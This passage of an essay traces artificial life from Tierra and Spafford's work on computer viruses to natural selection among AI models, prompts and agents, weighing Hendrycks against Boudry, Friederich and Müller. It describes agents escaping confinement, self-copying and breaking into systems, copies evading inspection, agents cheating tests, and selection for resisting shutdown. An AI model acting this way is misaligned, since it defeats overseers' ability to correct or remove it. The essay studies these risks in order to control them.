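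A programmer could also weaken these barriers by translating an evolved program into real machine code or by connecting the virtual machine to real equipment. A program that controls a robot arm, for example, can break things while still running inside the virtual machine. In his 1993 essay, Ray warned that even confined organisms were not necessarily harmless and advised researchers to restrict which peripheral devices the organisms could use.

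Ray was also confident because he thought digital organisms probably could not evolve on normal computers, where machine code is so brittle, though he noted that nobody had tested this. Cicala and colleagues have since weakened this argument with programs that evolved in the machine language of the Z80, a real processor, which was not designed for evolution. Their simulated world ran every program automatically, so the result doesn't show that programs could evolve loose on a network, but it is a good reason not to rely on brittle code as a safeguard.

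### Are computer viruses artificial life?

A computer virus inserts copies of itself into other programs and runs when they run. A worm, such as Morris's, runs independently and travels between machines. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, wrote a paper on whether computer viruses are alive for the proceedings of the 1990 ALife workshop and revised it for the field's journal. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) applied Farmer and Belin's list of the properties of life more strictly than they had.

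He granted that viruses store a description of themselves and respond to their surroundings. But he argued that the computer does the copying, much as a factory, rather than the blueprints, builds a photocopier. He also argued that viruses have no metabolism because the computer would use the same energy running a game. And unlike an animal, a virus would work again if someone took it apart and reassembled it later. He concluded that viruses are not alive and that nobody could make them so without drastically changing the definition of life.

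The arguments about copying and energy would exclude all software, including Tierra's programs, and the one about copying would also exclude biological viruses. Spafford's remarks on evolution are more useful because they separate computer viruses from Tierra's parasites. A virus called Den Zuk overwrites another virus, Brain, when it finds Brain on a system. A programmer wrote this behavior, which resembles predation, whereas Tierra's parasites evolved without anyone writing them. Some viruses scramble their code with each copy, which changes how the code looks but not what it does.

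Spafford doubted that a virus could ever evolve, because he expected that a virus with the code to evolve would be larger than most operating systems. This seems mistaken, since Tierra's tiny ancestor program evolved without any such code.

He thought viruses could be dangerous without being alive, and he compared experiments on them to work with smallpox or anthrax. "Self-reproducing code is easier to write than to control," he wrote. Even viruses meant to be harmless had done significant damage through bugs and unexpected interactions. One of his suggestions was to study viruses on custom systems so different from existing computers that a virus would be useless outside them. Tierra confined its programs in the same way.

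### What evolution adds to the risk

A program that only copies itself can do great damage through numbers. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes more than a million in 20 hours. But the copies are all alike, so a defence that stops one stops the rest. The antivirus scanners of the early 1990s depended on this, since they searched disks for a pattern of bytes typical of each known virus.

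If a program's copies vary and pass on their differences, a defence against them also selects for the copies that evade it. Suppose a scanner recognises 99 per cent of the disguises a virus can take. If every copy gets a new disguise at random, the scanner catches about 99 per cent of each generation. But if copies inherit their parent's disguise with small changes, most descendants of a copy that escapes will escape too. Dibbell describes how Mark Ludwig, an independent physicist, gave viruses this kind of inheritance in 1993 and reported that they easily evaded existing scanners. This is a narrow form of evolution, because the virus's disguise improves but it gains no new abilities.

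Other defences work without recognising the program. Spafford describes integrity checkers, which calculate a number from the contents of each file and report any file whose number later changes. They work against unknown viruses as well as known ones, because a virus has to alter files to spread. However, the files must be clean at the start, and the virus may have run before anyone notices the change. Even so, evolution weakens a rule about what any program may do much less than it weakens a list of known viruses.

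### Tierra on the network

Ray's most ambitious plan, proposed in 1994, was to release Tierra onto the internet. He hoped that a varied, changing network would favor complexity in a way that a single machine had not. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked volunteers to run Tierra in the background on spare processor time. More time would be free at night, so programs might evolve to detect idle machines, and even to migrate around the planet each day to stay on the night side.

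He wanted to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals more than 500 million years ago. People would then search the results for useful software and breed the promising programs, much as their ancestors had domesticated wild plants and animals. They would remove the programs' ability to copy themselves before giving them to users.

Many people feared that the programs would escape. Ray replied that they would travel only between copies of Tierra, and that the simulator, which did not evolve, would do all the sending. He compared this to email, arguing that the people who write messages are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their messages are harmless because they are only data. He also planned to strictly limit how much each organism could send. If traffic was still too heavy, he would penalize organisms for using the network, so that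 they would evolve to use it less. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. Ray told Dibbell that his explanation calmed nervous listeners, "but some of them continue to look nervous".

The comparison with email became less reassuring in May 2000, when the ILOVEYOU worm infected millions of computers because people opened an attachment. Spafford had already pointed out that a text file or spreadsheet can contain commands that an application carries out, so whether something is only data depends on the software that reads it. Tierra's messages were safer than email because only Tierra read them. But Ray also suggested making the harvested programs faster by translating them into code that ran directly on users' machines. This would have removed both of Tierra's barriers, and users would have had to trust that the programs could no longer copy themselves.

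In the summer of 1995, participants at the project's first workshop discussed its security. Ray (1995), in *Security*, reports that they unanimously dismissed the idea of an escape and worried about two other problems. One was privacy, because each copy of Tierra reported how fast it was running, which could reveal when someone was using the computer.

The other was that an outsider might hijack the network's computing power, for instance by introducing an organism that secretly worked on breaking codes. Ray thought the extra work would make such an organism lose out to the others, just as bananas planted in a rain forest die. Not everyone agreed, and Ray himself suggested that an attacker could get around this by setting up false machines that kept flooding the network with new copies. Everyone accepted that this could work. The group took the threat seriously enough that the programme in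 Ray (1996), *Second Tierra Workshop Report*, includes a session on one participant's efforts to subvert Tierra. These worries were more realistic than an escape, because an attacker who understood the system could deliberately do what evolution was unlikely to do by chance.

Danny Hillis, the founder of Thinking Machines, expected the main obstacle to be political. He doubted that people would give even spare processor time to programs that did nothing useful for them. *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995) lists 130 machines that seven institutions offered for a trial during the workshop. A year later, in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (1996), Ray still hoped to attract thousands of people.

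The digital Cambrian explosion did not happen. The network's ancestor was a "multicellular" program, in which several simulated processors ran different parts of the same code. Its sensors had bugs in early runs, and *Non-functional Sensory System* describes how the programs lost both the sensors and the division of labour. In a typical descendant, only 125 of the genome's 4,352 bytes were still in use. After the programmers fixed the bugs, the sensors and the division of labour survived, but the project's *Discussion* reports that the number of cell types never increased. No Tierra program is known to have escaped. This is only weak evidence that the barriers were strong, because programs that had evolved so little hardly tested them.

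### AI agents act on real computers

A language model's text output is also only data, but the software around an LLM agent carries out commands in it to run code, edit files or send messages. These commands are in the ordinary languages of real computers, so an agent that gets out of a virtual machine can still do everything it could do inside, whereas a Tierra program that got out would have been useless. A virtual machine around an agent can therefore provide only the first of Tierra's two barriers.

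Developers also deliberately weaken the first barrier, because many agents need internet access to be useful. An agent may also treat text on a web page or in an email as an instruction, which makes the distinction between data and program even less reliable than it was for Spafford's spreadsheets.

Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that AI agents had copied themselves in laboratory tests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their agents had gone beyond test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Together, these reports make it unsafe to assume that an agent will stay where its developers put it, although the laboratory copying does not show that an agent could survive for long on computers whose owners want to remove it.

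Some of Ray's precautions still help. An agent's tools correspond to his peripheral devices, and an agent that only summarises documents doesn't need to send email or install software. His limits on network traffic may work better for language models than they would have for Tierra, because the models are much larger. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about 13 days, whereas sending Tierra's ancestor would take less than a thousandth of a second.

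An agent could avoid this limit by copying only its instructions and memory, which are small, and continuing to use the same model over the internet. The company that runs the model could then cut off the copies if it could distinguish them from ordinary customers. Neither control works once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone can download them and run as many copies as their computers allow.

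## Natural selection among AI systems

When anyone can copy and alter a model, some versions will spread further than others, and the population may start to evolve. Farmer and Belin anticipated something like this in 1990, when they forecast a new class of organisms within fifty to a hundred years. They expected it to come whether or not anyone studied artificial life, because it would be profitable. One of their examples was a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the moon and build copies of themselves. The study estimated that 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start, and Farmer and Belin thought the return would be almost unlimited.

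They also expected artificial organisms to evolve much faster than animals do. People pass on what they have learned, and human culture changes far faster than bodies do. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed that bodies evolve in the same way, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked calves. Artificial organisms could pass on acquired changes because computers would be able to read and edit their descriptions. At first people would do the editing, for commercial reasons, and later the organisms would redesign their own offspring.

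Farmer and Belin thought these successors to humanity might be "glorious, enlightened creatures" or cold and malevolent ones, depending on who built them and why. They most feared military uses. If armies deployed weapons that reproduced themselves, governments might later agree to dismantle them but be unable to, so treaties had to be in place before deployment.

Their forecast can't have failed yet, because its window doesn't open until about 2040. They were right about the economic incentive and roughly right about hardware. They estimated that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each handling 100 bits per second, and expected computers to match that by about 2025. A single graphics card now exceeds this figure, although many estimates of the brain's power are far higher. They thought software would be harder, because programs would have to learn, write other programs and pursue goals in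 ill-defined surroundings. LLM agents now do all of this to some extent.

Farmer and Belin expected somebody to create a computer virus that would evolve far beyond its original form, but no such virus is known. Companies built useful systems that people copy, rather than organisms that copy themselves. Whether AI evolves in any worrying sense therefore depends largely on the effects of selection when people do the copying.

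### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three. The conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks also applies them to web browsers, where Chrome spread, rivals imitated it, and Internet Explorer died out.

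To check the conditions for AI, one has to decide what counts as an individual. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, but they are identical, so selection has nothing to choose between. The individual is better thought of as a version, and a generation as one round of copying with changes:

| Individual | Source of variation | What a copy inherits | Typical generation | Who usually decides what to copy |
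|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, or merging with other models | Most of the parameters | Days to months | Developers, and users of published models |
| Prompt | Rewording by a person or a language model | Most of the text | Seconds to days | Users, or a scoring program |
| Agent | Changes to its instructions, memory or tools | The files it starts with | Minutes to weeks | Its operator, or occasionally another agent |

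All three kinds of individual can meet Lewontin's conditions, and researchers already evolve some of them on purpose. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic arithmetic and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

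Inheritance is less clear when a company trains a new model from scratch, but Hendrycks still counts this as inheritance because the company reuses designs and data that worked before. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) shows experimentally that selection can operate when offspring inherit a network's design but none of its trained parameters. Each network has a 100-bit genotype, which encodes the program that sets the network up. The network learns both to classify images and to copy genotypes. Its mistakes in copying its own genotype become mutations, and its accuracy on the images determines its fertility.

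Hendrycks also suggests that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. This is plausible for prompts and for agents that edit their own files, but training a large model takes months.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, traits pass from parents to offspring, and populations change in many small steps. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once. A company's line of models gains little from having the best idea first if rivals adopt it within weeks.

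Boudry and Friederich also ask where the variation would come from. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so random errors supply hardly any of it. So far, people have introduced nearly all the changes deliberately, either directly or through programs they set to the task.

### A small advantage and a human veto

A variant that makes up 1 per cent of a population and leaves 5 per cent more copies than its rivals in every generation will reach half of the population in about 95 generations. The ratio of the variant to its rivals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so the two are equal after t generations, where 1.05ᵗ = 99 and t = ln 99 / ln 1.05. This growth takes about three months if a generation lasts a day, and about 95 years if it lasts a year.

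Suppose people inspect the copies and delete a share v of the variant before it can spread again. The growth factor becomes 1.05 × (1 − v), which falls below 1 once v exceeds about 4.8 per cent. If the inspectors catch only one copy in ten, the factor is 0.945, and the variant shrinks from 1 per cent of the population to 0.1 per cent in about 41 generations. Inspection that misses most copies can therefore outweigh a small growth advantage, as long as the inspectors don't delete harmless rivals at the same rate.

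The calculation changes if some copies can escape inspection and pass on the trait that hides them. Suppose one in a thousand of the variant's copies has this trait at the start. These copies are only one in 100,000 of the whole population, but they keep the full growth factor of 1.05 and make up half the population after about 236 generations. The veto then only delays the variant, giving the inspectors about 140 generations to find a better test.

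### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfish ones to, because he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI, with less checking, will tend to beat more careful ones. After a year without a serious mistake, a firm will be tempted to remove the human checks to save money. He thinks the history of AI already shows this pattern. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess and plays far better, but the reasons for its moves are much harder to follow. Developers accepted this because they wanted the performance.

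Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so he expects it to do better in general. Or suppose a firm has two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. The second is more likely to survive. Animals also evolve to cooperate, mainly with relatives or partners who can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from AIs that surpass them.

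Hendrycks's most convincing example is the entangled system, because the trait spreads even though nobody wants it. Banks still run decades-old software partly because replacing it is risky. But that software doesn't deceive anyone or seek power, and his conclusion requires AI that does.

His broad definition of selfishness hides this gap. He says that an AI that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts AIs as selfish when they help people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. In both cases the AI is doing what its owner asked. The harm may be real, but it isn't evidence that the AI would act against its owner. Browsers are also an awkward example for him, since Chrome spread largely because people preferred it.

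### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, made a more careful version of the case in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and they distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it did among the self-copying programs in Tierra.

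They consider the ecosystem scenario much more dangerous, and they don't think it requires great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It also reports their view that self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, because it would depend on the same ones.

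Boudry and Friederich had already drawn much the same distinction, between domesticated and feral AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, but they disagree with him about the present. Hendrycks treats market competition as natural selection, while Boudry and Friederich compare it to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeding can be ruthless and still produce gentle animals, because the breeder decides which ones reproduce. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. Dogs pass this test, and people put down dogs that attack them. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates.

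Companies compete to offer the AI systems customers want, which are mostly obedient and helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich also consider aviation, another risky technology. Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, partly because regulators can ground an aircraft. The comparison works for AI only to the extent that customers and regulators notice dangerous systems in time and can withdraw them.

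Müller and his co-authors think that some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and he is right that this makes it a breeder scenario. But some of the agents cheated on a test meant to detect made-up tool use, so a breeder can still get traits that nobody wanted.

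### Does selection for ability weaken control?

The strongest objection to comparing AI systems with domestic animals is that breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred for milk, fur or larger plants, which did not affect whether they could control the organisms. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people have more of it. Breeders selected for tameness more than this objection allows, but they never tried to produce animals more intelligent than themselves.

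Boudry replies by pointing to chess computers, which programmers have improved for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example refutes the idea that every gain in ability weakens control. It is less reassuring about agents that write code and use the internet. A chess program's skill is useless outside chess, but an agent that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at finding them in the software that confines it.

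Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is somewhat risky, but answers that animal breeders also worked this way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. A faulty AI model could do more damage than a dog that passes every test and then bites someone, however, because a company may have thousands of copies of the model at work when the fault appears.

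Farmer and Belin called breeding a comparatively weak tool because even the most altered plants and animals remain fairly close to natural forms. AI developers have an advantage over breeders because they can also retrain a model directly. Boudry argues that they do so whenever a model appears to deceive people, so deception currently reduces a model's chances of being kept. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, since a model's spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

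If a developer keeps the versions of an AI system that pass a safety test, a version that passes by misleading the testers benefits from doing so. Ofria's organisms in Avida benefited in this way by halting during his test, although they had no goals and he controlled which mutants stayed in the population.

### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich's comparison assumes that someone controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues object that once a model is published, thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors choose what to copy and change. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for the ability to attract attention, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers.

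Boudry calls this breeding by many hands, which is how people produced most crops and dogs. Varied preferences should also make AIs less likely to all end up alike, just as dog breeders produced both poodles and huskies. He adds that a criminal who breeds malicious software is still a breeder, so the danger comes from the criminal's intentions.

His point about variety holds for traits that breeders disagree about. But nearly every dog breed is tame around people, because nearly every breeder wanted that. A trait that appeals to all kinds of users, such as seeming trustworthy, could spread through every line of AI in the same way, whether or not the systems deserved the trust.

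If some AI did begin to reproduce in the wild, people would try to remove it. Müller and colleagues compare such attempts to antibiotics because both favour whatever survives unless they work completely. The calculation with hidden copies shows the same effect. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend absolute central human control over AI reproduction. No government could now achieve this for models that people have already downloaded.

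Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eliminate but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey, but those species mostly evolved together. Predators that people introduced to islands have exterminated many kinds of birds, and Boudry himself mentions the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction. He thinks AI would be different because well-behaved systems would help hunt down the feral ones. Despite disagreeing with Müller and colleagues, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

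### Who copies, and which traits spread

The dispute is partly about facts that people could record, such as who decides what gets copied. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an AI system can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions, what changes them, what selects among them, and which outside systems it can use. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of what each agent descended from.

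Such records would show how many agents were started by other agents without a person's approval, and for how many rounds this continued. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which language models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. A single escape would not amount to evolution either. For the ecosystem scenario, the copies would have to make further copies and pass on differences that affect how well they spread.

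The other fact is whether the traits that help an AI spread are the ones people want. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, separates two influences on a trait:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how strongly an agent has the trait, and w is the number of copies it leaves. Bars mark averages, so Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average strength over one generation. The first term on the right is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers differences between an agent and its copies, including any that developers introduce by retraining.

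Suppose 20 agents out of 100 resist being switched off. Between them they leave 30 copies, because staff find them troublesome to remove, while the other 80 leave one copy each. The share that resists rises from 20 to 27 per cent. If developers then retrain the copies and remove the trait from half of those that inherited it, the share falls to 14 per cent. The selection term is 0.08 and the retraining term is −0.15, so retraining outweighs selection. Hendrycks's argument requires the first term to be positive for harmful traits and large enough to overcome the second. Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep the total negative. Neither side gives measurements of these terms for real AI systems, but pedigrees would make it possible to estimate them.

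A company and its users may also want different things. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users too much. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many users complained that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. Their attachment helped GPT-4o survive, but OpenAI made both decisions and could have refused to bring it back. Once a model is published, users who like a flattering version can keep copying it.
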